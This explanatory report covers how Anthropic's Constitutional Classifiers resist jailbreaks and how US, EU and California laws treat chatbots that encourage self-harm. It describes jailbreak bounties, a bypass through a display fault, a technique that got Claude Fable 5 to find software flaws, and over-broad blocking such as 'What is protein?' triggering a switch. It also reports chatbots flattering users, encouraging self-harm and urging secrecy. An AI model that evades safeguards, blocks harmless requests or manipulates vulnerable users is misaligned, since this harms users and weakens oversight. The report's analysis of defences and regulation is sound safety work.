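Text that the first filter misses never reaches the reasoning model, however, so the first filter needs a very high detection rate. In Domyn's test, Llama Guard 4 missed 18% of the self-harm texts, while Qwen3Guard in strict mode missed only 2%. But if Qwen3Guard flagged almost half of a product's harmless messages, as it did with the web snippets, the reasoning model would review nearly half the traffic and much of the saving would disappear.

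## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a filter built for a narrow danger

Most open guardrail models are meant to cover every kind of harm. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers have spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the classifiers. They hold up well, partly because of the method and partly because weapons information is unusually well suited to filtering.

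In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that defeat a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. They reason that a non-expert would need detailed, correct help with many steps to build such a weapon, so one leaked answer matters much less than a technique that gets the model to help with every step.

### From written rules to a filter

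The method starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on what the filter should block and allow. (This is separate from *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have.) The rules on chemical weapons forbid help with obtaining, producing or weaponising chemicals listed in an international treaty. A much longer list covers what the filter should let through, such as school chemistry, cooking, batteries and common medicines.

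The second list also includes planning a school shooting and creating a fake ID. Anthropic presumably relies on Claude's training and other safeguards for these, because this filter is meant only to recognise chemical weapons.

A language model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse then writes questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites some of them in the form of known attacks. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless text from contractors and trains the classifiers on all of it. If the rules change, the company can generate new examples without waiting for users to supply them.

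The 2025 system uses one classifier to check the user's message and another to check Claude's answer as it appears. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

Since the product cannot take back a stop, one false spike is enough to ruin a harmless answer. The training gradually takes this into account by scoring the classifier on

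score after *t* tokens = (1 − ω) × *p*(*t*) + ω × max(*p*(1), …, *p*(*t*)),

where *p*(*t*) is the estimate after token *t*, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. By the end, only the highest estimate so far counts. Using that rule from the start could make training unstable, because each example would correct the classifier at only one token.

The user may still read something dangerous before the answer stops. In a test of 10,000 attacks, Sharma and colleagues found that harmful information appeared before the stop in 1.17%.

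### What the 2025 tests measured

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that could extract answers to ten weapons-related questions. About 183 people actively participated, and the company estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

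However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. It showed that a filter could withstand this much effort, but no company could have sold a chatbot that refused so often.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it on computer-generated attacks. Claude blocked 95% of the attacks with the classifiers and 14% with its training alone. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Running Claude with them took 23.7% more computing. The people in the bounty programme spent their 4,720 hours attacking the earlier version, so the 0.38-point increase was not measured on the filter they tested.

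One apparent success in the programme came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept showing the answer for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it. A company that tests only its classifier would miss this kind of fault.

### Reading the question with the answer

The output classifier judged Claude's answers without seeing the questions, and further testing showed that some harmful answers looked innocent on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. Testers found fewer serious flaws, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

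To reduce computation, the team screened exchanges in two stages, as OpenAI does for self-harm. A lightweight check selected which exchanges to send to a classifier that needed more computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, traces this approach to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, which used a lightweight first step to reject most candidates.

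In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activity while it writes. Claude has already done those calculations, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combined their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious flaws found per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
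|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| The same, in two stages | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The final version uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but this overstates the progress because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The figures for flaws are based on very few cases. Testers found one serious flaw in the final version in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, and two in the single classifier in 226,000 attempts.

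The bounty programme also didn't find everything. According to a footnote, experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, almost all refusals could be mistakes. That rate means 500 refusals per million requests, so if one request in a million came from someone trying to build a weapon, at most one refusal in 500 would be correct. Anthropic can accept this because the mistakes are rare and mostly deprive a user of one answer, while failing to block a dangerous request could contribute to a mass killing.

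### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, handles false alarms with less disruption to the user. Its classifiers cover hacking, a large part of biology and chemistry, and some work on building advanced AI models. When they block a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the app tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Neither model answers requests that try to extract hidden reasoning. The classifiers don't cover self-harm, which Anthropic handles with separate measures such as the helpline banner.

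The switch was not always visible. Fortune reported that Anthropic covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research at launch, then reversed the policy after a backlash. According to Willison, the company apologised and made those switches visible too.

Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless to make it less likely that a dangerous one gets through, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This "safety margin" was larger for Fable 5 than ever before. Just after the launch, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's early data showed a switch in fewer than 5% of sessions.

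Days after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's filter that made the model identify software flaws. The US government restricted exports of the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests, and restored access on 1 July.

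In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The essay separately announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model.

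Anthropic says US government testers found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong, but it thinks making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models, a filter cannot reliably tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model.

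### Why weapons information suits a filter

Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who asks for them, so the filter can focus on the content. Experts can define that content in advance by listing chemicals and steps.

The right answer to a question about self-harm depends on who is asking. A nurse, a frightened friend or someone planning an overdose might each ask, "What happens after an overdose?" The nurse needs clinical facts, the friend needs an emergency number, and the person planning an overdose needs someone to notice the danger they are in. A list of forbidden subjects can't separate them because they all ask the same question.

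Encouragement is even harder to define. It may contain no dangerous information, as in the affectionate last message that Sewell Setzer allegedly received. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. Their result on output filters concerns cases where harm is difficult to judge.

Hacking falls between the two. A request to find a flaw in a program may come from its owner or from a thief, and Anthropic has had to use more than the text of the request to tell them apart. Security professionals can apply for verified access to the Opus models, and for Opus 5 and 5.5 Anthropic also considers how much it trusts the account. Something similar could help the nurse if a hospital set up the chatbot for its staff, but a person in crisis has no comparable credential.

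The two dangers also differ in how much damage a single miss can do. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a weapons project that needs many steps to succeed. They assume that each step works 95% of the time with an unguarded chatbot. With the filter in place, their most successful tester would get full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, and half the detail gives a 50% chance of success. Each step then works 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77% of the time. For a project with *N* steps,

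P(success) = *q*^*N*,

where *q* is the chance that one step works. Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls from about 8% to about two in a million. The numbers are invented and real steps aren't independent, but a leaky filter can clearly still break a long chain.

A single reply that encourages self-harm may be enough to cause harm. A filter that catches 90% of harmful replies has an 88% chance of letting through at least one of 20 such replies.

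Grading answers about weapons is also easier than grading replies to people in distress. Anthropic scores an answer by how many of the expected technical facts it contains, though this method has sometimes counted general knowledge as usable instructions. Even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about how to grade replies to people in distress. A company that generated thousands of training examples from its own rules would repeat any mistake in those rules throughout the examples.

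Unlike most people in despair, the bounty hunters were also trying to defeat the filter, so their hours of attacks indicate little about how often a filter would miss someone who hints at a plan in passing. To find that out, clinicians have to read ordinary conversations, as they did for Ash.

### What could carry over

Of the harmful content a chatbot might produce, instructions for self-harm are among the most like weapons information, because experts can describe them in advance and a chatbot has little reason to give them to the general public. A classifier trained from written rules could screen the chatbot's answers for these instructions while leaving users free to talk about how they feel.

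The list of permitted content would matter at least as much as the forbidden list. Sharma and colleagues found that specifying what is allowed is essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests. For self-harm, the permitted list would include grief, past attempts, questions about a friend, clinical work and fiction. Clinicians and people who have been through a crisis would be better qualified to write it than engineers.

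Reading the question and answer together would help a filter catch harmful agreement, such as "yes, you should". The filter would also need something like OpenAI's safety summaries to take account of earlier conversations.

Staged screening may be the most useful part. Suppose that 500 messages in a million show signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimates, and that a probe that takes little compute passes on 5.5% of all messages, including all 500. A second check is then applied to those 55,000 messages. If it catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces 450 correct flags and 545 wrong ones, so about 45% of its flags are correct. If the same check were applied to all million messages, only about 4% would be.

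That estimate assumes that the probe misses nothing and that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. The second assumption is a little safer than usual, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two such classifiers did with each other. But they measured this on weapons questions, and a probe for distress could learn the same kind of shortcuts Fomin found.

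Fallback for a user at risk should switch to the model that handles such conversations best, which was OpenAI's original reason for sending them to a reasoning model. A weaker model is safer for weapons questions because it contains less dangerous knowledge, but it may be worse at detecting that someone is in danger. Anthropic's visible notice is worth copying if the wording is gentle, since an unannounced change in tone could unsettle someone who trusts the chatbot.

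The wide safety margin carries over only to mild responses, such as showing a helpline. Stopping an answer midway would also need changes. It keeps dangerous instructions off the screen, but someone who has just said they want to die would see the reply break off mid-sentence. The product should replace the rest of the reply with a supportive message and a way to reach a person.

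## The Texas ban: systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime

Since 1 January 2026, section 552.052 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code has barred anyone from developing or deploying AI "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to harm themselves, harm another person or engage in criminal activity. This law applies to every company, whereas Anthropic chose for itself what its classifiers should block. The full text is in the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025).

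The ban is part of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which applies to anyone who does business in Texas or makes a product that Texans use. That includes California companies such as OpenAI. But the ban depends on what the company intended. In the cases described so far, chatbots encouraged harm, or allegedly did, because their makers had trained them to agree or to keep people talking. Nobody has shown that a company wanted a user to die or commit a crime, so the ban probably doesn't apply to those products.

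### From "effect" to "intentionally aims"

Texas lawmakers introduced a broader bill in December 2024, with extensive rules for "high-risk" AI systems, then cut it back (Ferraro and Saber, 2025, *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*). What appears to be an early version, described in National Law Review, would have banned subliminal or deceptive techniques with the "objective or effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The word "effect" would have let the state act against a company that meant no harm.

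A new bill, HB 149, replaced it in 2025 and dropped that test. As filed, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* provided that an AI system "shall not be intentionally developed or deployed to incite or encourage" the same three kinds of harm. A House committee then rewrote the sentence into its final form, which appears in the Legislature's *Bill Analysis*.

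In the filed version, "intentionally" appeared next to "developed or deployed". The state could have argued that building the chatbot on purpose was enough, although "to incite" already implied a harmful purpose. The final version rules out that argument by requiring the encouragement itself to be intentional. It may also widen the ban slightly, because "in a manner" covers how a company deploys a system as well as what the system is for. An ordinary app with one character written to urge users towards suicide would plausibly break the rule.

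Foreseeable harm remains only in the Act's statement of purpose. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), courts must read the Act broadly to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks". A lawyer for the state could cite this to argue for a broad reading of "intentionally aims". The company's lawyer could respond with another clause, which forbids reading the chapter in a way that restricts free speech. Texas Policy Research's *HB 149 Legislative Priority* suggests the committee softened the bill because of concerns about overreach, enforceability and constitutional challenges.

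### What a company can know without intending it

The chapter doesn't define "intentionally". A court might look to the Texas Penal Code, although it governs crimes and this is a civil law. Under the code, people cause a result intentionally if they consciously aim or desire to cause it, and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is reasonably certain to cause it. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and criminally negligent if they ought to have been aware of one.

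The difference between intending and knowing is large for a product with many users. Take the service from the first section, with a million weekly users, of whom 1,500 show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose its chatbot encourages the plan of one in 1,000 of those users each week. The chance that this happens at least once in four weeks is

1 − 0.999^6,000 ≈ 99.8%.

A company that had measured that rate would know its product was almost certain to encourage someone's suicide within the month. But the company would not be trying to cause that result, just as a carmaker is not trying to cause the crashes it can predict.

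A court can infer an aim from conduct, so a company that kept a feature after learning that it worked mainly by pushing people towards self-harm would be at some risk. Section 552.052 doesn't require a "sole intent", as other parts of the chapter do, so it would cover a company that wanted both profit and the harm. It probably wouldn't cover one that wanted attention and merely tolerated the harm. Ferraro and Saber, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, recommend keeping a record of each system's intended purposes as protection against such claims, though the maker of almost any companion app could truthfully record that its purpose is to keep people company.

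### Complaints, cures and defences

Only the state's attorney general can bring a case under the ban. A bereaved family would have to sue on other grounds, such as defective design, as the Raines have in California.

A single complaint submitted through a website, even an unsworn one, lets the attorney general open an investigation and formally demand information about a system's training data, known limitations and safeguards. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) notes that the Act gives no power to investigate without a complaint, but that the attorney general can also act on violations found through investigations under other state laws.

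Before suing a company, the attorney general must send it a written notice and wait 60 days. If the company fixes the problem by then and documents the fix, the state can't sue. Otherwise, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers uncurable, plus $2,000 to $40,000 for each day the violation continues. The court can also order the company to stop.

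A grace period makes more sense for a missing website notice than for a company that set out to encourage suicide. Such a company could switch the feature off on day 59 and pay no penalty, unless the violation can't be cured. The ban still applies to companies testing products in Texas's "sandbox", a programme that suspends some rules for up to 36 months.

A company is not liable if someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. That would probably protect the maker of a general-purpose chatbot that an extremist group had instructed to recruit attackers, but not the group itself.

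Another defence covers a company that discovers a violation through user feedback, testing, or following state guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The bill as filed required the company to cure the violation as well as discover it, but the final text mentions only discovery. Read literally, it would protect a company that learned of the problem from its users and did nothing. A court might well reject that reading, but the company could argue for it.

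The defence also fits oddly with a ban on intentional conduct, because people don't normally discover their own intentions. It makes more sense for a large company whose managers discover what one team has been doing.

### Texas sues OpenAI under other laws

On 23 October 2026, Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), the state alleges that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety" and cites the Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge shootings. The alleged harms are close to those listed in section 552.052, but the state brought both its claims under other laws, one against deceptive trade practices and one on children's online safety, not the AI Act.

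Texas probably chose a deception claim because it depends on what OpenAI told consumers, so the state doesn't have to prove that the company wanted anyone to be hurt. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) describes the attorney general's growing use of that law against technology companies and his power to demand sworn testimony before suing. Timing may have mattered too, since much of the conduct in the cases Texas cites took place in 2025, before the ban took effect.

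The older law also offers strong remedies. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Texas wants up to $10,000 per violation and a court order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop it from giving tips on suicide and violence. OpenAI replied much as it had to the eight other states that sued that month.

There appears to be no public case under section 552.052 as of early December 2026. The ban may still have had an effect, because a company that received a notice and fixed the problem would never appear in court.

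Because only the attorney general can enforce the ban, enforcement also depends on that person's priorities. Attorney General Ken Paxton was running for the US Senate when he sued OpenAI. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reports that Paxton's campaign had the backing of Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk. This doesn't make the claims against OpenAI wrong, but if an attorney general chose to leave a company alone, nobody else could enforce the ban against it.

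### The EU: objective or effect

The EU still uses the test that Texas dropped. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans several uses of AI, and two of the bans could cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm. One concerns subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and the other concerns exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

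Both bans cover distorting someone's behaviour as either an objective or an effect, but only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025, though they don't bind the courts. One example is a well-being chatbot meant to promote healthy habits. The ban applies if the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and urges them to exercise to excess without rest or water, and some users could be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, even if the provider intended none of this. Another example is an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture.

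The guidelines also recognize that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it. This is relevant to unintended flattery like GPT-4o's in April 2025.

A claim under Article 5 would still require a good deal of proof. Agreeing with someone is not always manipulation, and the person must have made a decision that they would not otherwise have made. A company could argue, as OpenAI has about Adam Raine, that the user was suicidal before the first conversation. Under the guidelines, loneliness alone is not a vulnerability covered by the second ban, because anyone can be lonely. A lonely adult would therefore have to rely on the first ban, although the second protects children because of their age.

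### The GUARD Act: knowing or reckless

The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would protect only minors, was approved 22–0 by the Judiciary Committee on 30 April 2026. It would punish companies whose chatbots solicit minors to commit self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit conduct with them, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). A company would be guilty if it knew of the danger or recklessly disregarded it, so prosecutors would have to prove more than a harmful effect, but not that the company intended harm.

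These penalties would be criminal, unlike those in Texas. The bill as introduced in October 2025 set a maximum fine of $100,000 per offence, but press accounts differ on the penalties in the committee's version.

The bill would also ban companies from offering minors AI companions that simulate relationships or emotional interaction. Enforcing this ban would not require proof that a chatbot encouraged anything, so it would be much easier to apply than the rule on soliciting self-harm. It resembles Character.AI's own ban on open-ended chat.

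Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026. In June, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described federal action as uncertain. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

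A federal law prohibiting states from enforcing AI rules could end the Texas ban, depending on its wording. When Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he attached a message telling state agencies to protect their federal funding if federal law came to prohibit such enforcement.

### One companion app under four standards

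A hypothetical companion app remembers what users confide. It also flatters them, because its maker trained it on users' ratings and on how long they stayed. An internal filter flags conversations about self-harm, and the maker has seen the weekly totals but changed nothing. When a user who is already unhappy describes a plan to hurt himself, the app tells him that it understands and that he knows best.

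A fourth possible standard is foreseeability, where the test is what a reasonable company would have expected to happen, regardless of what this one intended or knew. Courts use it in ordinary negligence cases, and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have applied a version of it to children's companion chatbots.

| Standard | What the state would have to show | Likely result |
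|---|---|---|
| Texas: intention | The maker aimed to encourage self-harm | Outside |
| EU: objective or effect | Manipulation or an exploited vulnerability changed the user's behaviour, with significant harm caused or reasonably likely | Uncertain for an adult, stronger for a child |
| GUARD Act: knowledge or recklessness | The maker knew of or consciously ignored the risk that the companion would solicit self-harm by minors | Outside for an adult. For a minor, depends on what the maker knew, but the companion ban would apply anyway |
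| Foreseeability | A reasonable maker would have expected such replies and guarded against them | Probably inside |

The flags are weaker evidence for the state than they seem, because they show that people at risk use the app but not what the companion said in reply. In the first section's example, about 88% of a filter's flags were also wrong. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would want more direct evidence of the harm, such as a sample of replies that the maker had read and ignored. Foreseeability is easier to prove, because a reasonable company that saw so many flags would have checked the replies.

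The standards also differ in how much they encourage the maker to monitor conversations. If liability depends on knowledge, a company may prefer not to read them, though deliberately avoiding the facts can itself be reckless. A foreseeability standard removes most of that advantage, because ignorance is no excuse if a reasonable company would have found out. The EU's test does too, because a product can have a harmful effect whether or not its maker monitors it. Texas encourages monitoring by protecting companies that discover a violation, but the maker of this companion already faces little risk of liability under the ban.

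A law that banned every product capable of foreseeable harm would ban nearly all large language models, because any of them will foreseeably say something harmful to someone. A law that required reasonable care against foreseeable harm would be more workable. A court could then ask whether the maker had tested long conversations, trained the companion to disagree with users, and made sure that flags triggered a response.

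### Is intention the right test?

One argument for the Texas approach is that it gives companies clear notice, since a company knows whether it is trying to make people hurt themselves but may not know whether a regulator will decide that its chatbot's warmth had a distorting effect. National Law Review similarly describes the intent-based framework as potentially easier to put into practice than the risk assessments used in the EU and Colorado.

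The intent requirement also narrows a ban that is otherwise very wide. "Criminal activity" has no threshold of seriousness, so it covers shoplifting and trespassing at a protest as well as murder. New York's MyCity chatbot told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, which is illegal. If encouraging a crime in effect, or foreseeably, were enough to break a rule like this one, the maker of almost any general-purpose chatbot could break it repeatedly, and companies would respond by blocking crime fiction and questions about the law.

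The free-speech argument for requiring intent is strong, but the requirement doesn't fully protect the Texas ban. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a US state can punish people for advocating crime only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Section 552.052 requires intent, but it doesn't require that the harm be imminent or likely. In 2014, Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on intentionally encouraging or advising suicide, while upholding the ban on assisting it. If chatbot output counts as speech, which the judge in Garcia's case left open, a court could reach the same result in Texas. Removing the intent requirement would make the ban even more vulnerable.

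The argument against the intent test is that it misses the usual way chatbots encourage harm. The ban could cover a group that uses an open model to build a chatbot that incites attacks, or someone who trains one to goad strangers into suicide. But these people may be anonymous or abroad, and are unlikely to answer a notice from the Texas attorney general. When the companies he can reach cause harm, it is usually a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

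A lower standard of fault is easier to justify in a narrower law. Recklessness seems a reasonable standard for a product that encourages children to harm themselves, because the harm is grave and a company can check for it, but it would be harsh for every chatbot that gives an adult bad advice about a minor offence. Texas covered both cases in one sentence, and the only standard that could safely apply to both was intent, which excludes most of the products likely to cause the harm.

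## California's Adam's Law: a list of features and behaviours

California's Adam's Law lists features that companies must switch off by default in children's chatbots and behaviours they must try to prevent, whereas the Texas ban depends on what a company intended. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, and most of its duties take effect on 1 July 2027.

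### SB 243: a protocol for every user

California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. A company may not let a companion chatbot talk to anyone, adult or child, unless it has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

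SB 243 sets no standard for how well the protocol must work, so a company whose filter missed half of the users at risk could still meet the requirement to have one. From July 2027, companies must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, but that number can't show how many people the filter missed. OpenAI praised the law. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called it "basically a Nothing Burger", Newsday reported.

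### AB 1064: "not foreseeably capable"

On the day SB 243 became law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has a copy titled *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025). The bill would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six things. These included encouraging self-harm, violence or illegal activity, and putting validation of the user ahead of accuracy or the child's safety.

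No large language model could pass that test if a court read it literally. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm in one answer per million would be far safer than any product on the market. But if it gave children ten million answers a day, about ten would break the rule, and the company could foresee these failures.

Newsom wrote that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Industry groups had argued the same. They said ordinary weight-loss tips could count as encouragement if the user had an undisclosed eating disorder.

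That argument is incomplete because a company could have changed its product to fall outside the bill's definition. A chatbot counted as a companion chatbot only if it remembered users, asked unprompted questions about their feelings and sustained a dialogue about personal matters. A company could have kept a homework assistant available to children by removing one of those features, such as the unprompted questions. The bill would have worked partly as a design control, but an uncertain one, because a company could not be sure how much a court would expect it to remove.

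### The ballot measure

Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, and OpenAI then proposed rival California ballot measures. On 9 January 2026 they merged the measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the act would require age assurance, give parents more control and prevent manipulation through emotional dependency or simulated romance. The alliance surprised observers because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

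Other child-safety groups objected to the measure's contents and to a company helping to write its own regulations. One of them, Children Now, said the measure had numerous loopholes. The sponsors had paused the effort by April, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), and did not revive it. Lawmakers built on the measure's framework in SB 1119 and the nearly identical AB 2023.

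### Defaults that only a parent can change

SB 1119 requires four default settings for any user under 18 whom a company admits:

- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones.
- The product sends no push notifications.
- A single continuous session lasts no more than one hour.
- The child spends no more than two hours a day on all of the company's companion chatbots.

Each of these settings stays in place unless a parent links an account and changes it. That improves on ChatGPT's parental alerts and quiet hours, which protect only children whose parents have linked an account.

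The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. They can return to stored conversations, as long as the company doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. The company may even leave full memory on by default if it has effective controls to keep its safeguards from weakening, such as stopping the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier conversations on high-risk topics.

Adam Raine was 16, so the looser rule would have applied to him. Under Adam's Law, OpenAI could have left memory on, but only with controls to keep it from adding to the dependence his family describes.

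The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a stricter draft from June 2026, which included an "ephemeral mode" that would have deleted a child's conversations from the company's systems within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory. That would have protected privacy, but it could also have destroyed the main evidence in a case like the Raines'. The final law instead requires a company to keep the relevant records for at least three years if it has alerted a parent to an imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

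The final definition of memory also exempts information needed for the child's safety, so a company could use something like OpenAI's safety summaries even with memory switched off.

### How good is the evidence for the defaults?

The legislature's committees appear to have cited no trial in which any of these defaults reduced self-harm. The evidence is indirect, and it is stronger for some defaults than for others.

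Limits on use have the best support, because OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Adam's family says he was using ChatGPT for 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, so a two-hour limit would have cut his use by almost half. If we again assume that each answer has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rules, cutting 1,000 answers to 540 would lower the chance of at least one failure from 63% to 42%, which is worthwhile but still leaves a lot of risk.

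The one-hour session limit may do less, because it is based on time, while the safeguards seem to weaken as messages accumulate. The law also sets no minimum break between sessions, so a 16-year-old could step away briefly and then reopen the same conversation with all its earlier messages. A limit on the number of messages would address this more directly, but the law includes one only as an optional way to control the product's memory for older teenagers.

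The daily limit applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a child can spend two hours on ChatGPT and two more on Character.AI. But it should inconvenience few teenagers, since OpenAI says they spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. The limit therefore mostly affects the heaviest users, who most need it.

The case for disabling memory is plausible but less well supported. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. The legislature's analysis of AB 1064 cites a test in which a chatbot urged a recovering drug user to take the drug again to get through a week's work. The analysis presents this as a danger of chatbots that know their users well, but the title of the paper it cites, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggests that the main cause was training on users' reactions,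 which disabling memory wouldn't change.

Push notifications give a child a reason to return, and a child loses little without them. But Sewell Setzer's mother alleged that Character.AI sent him emails, which may not count as push notifications. A company could therefore turn push notifications off by default, as the law requires, and still email children.

### Fourteen behaviours and "reasonable measures"

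Adam's Law also lists 14 things that a chatbot should not do with a child, many of which match the cases described earlier. The list includes encouraging self-harm. It also includes discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Adam, and discouraging breaks, which would cover the guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes in De Freitas and colleagues' study. Other entries include claiming to be human or conscious, simulating romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging emotional reliance, and telling the child to hide how much they use the product.

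The rule on romance makes some dangerous messages easier to catch, because a company can ban all romantic language addressed to a child without understanding why a particular message is dangerous. A filter for such language should have caught the affectionate last message that Sewell's chatbot allegedly sent him, which a filter for encouragement of suicide would probably have missed.

A company must take "reasonable measures" to prevent these behaviours. This is the main change from AB 1064, and it means that one bad answer no longer proves a violation. A court would ask whether the company had trained and tested the chatbot with proper care. Nobody yet knows how much care is enough, which is the weakness of this standard.

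The list leaves out encouraging illegal acts in general, which AB 1064 had included. Adam's Law covers encouraging a child to hurt others physically or cause them severe emotional harm, and encouraging the use of narcotics or alcohol. It doesn't mention shoplifting, fraud or vandalism. The omission avoids the Texas ban's problem of treating minor offences the same as murder, but a chatbot that coaxed a child into selling stolen goods would break the law only if another provision applied. A company might have to consider this risk in its risk assessment, which covers foreseeable financial harm to the child.

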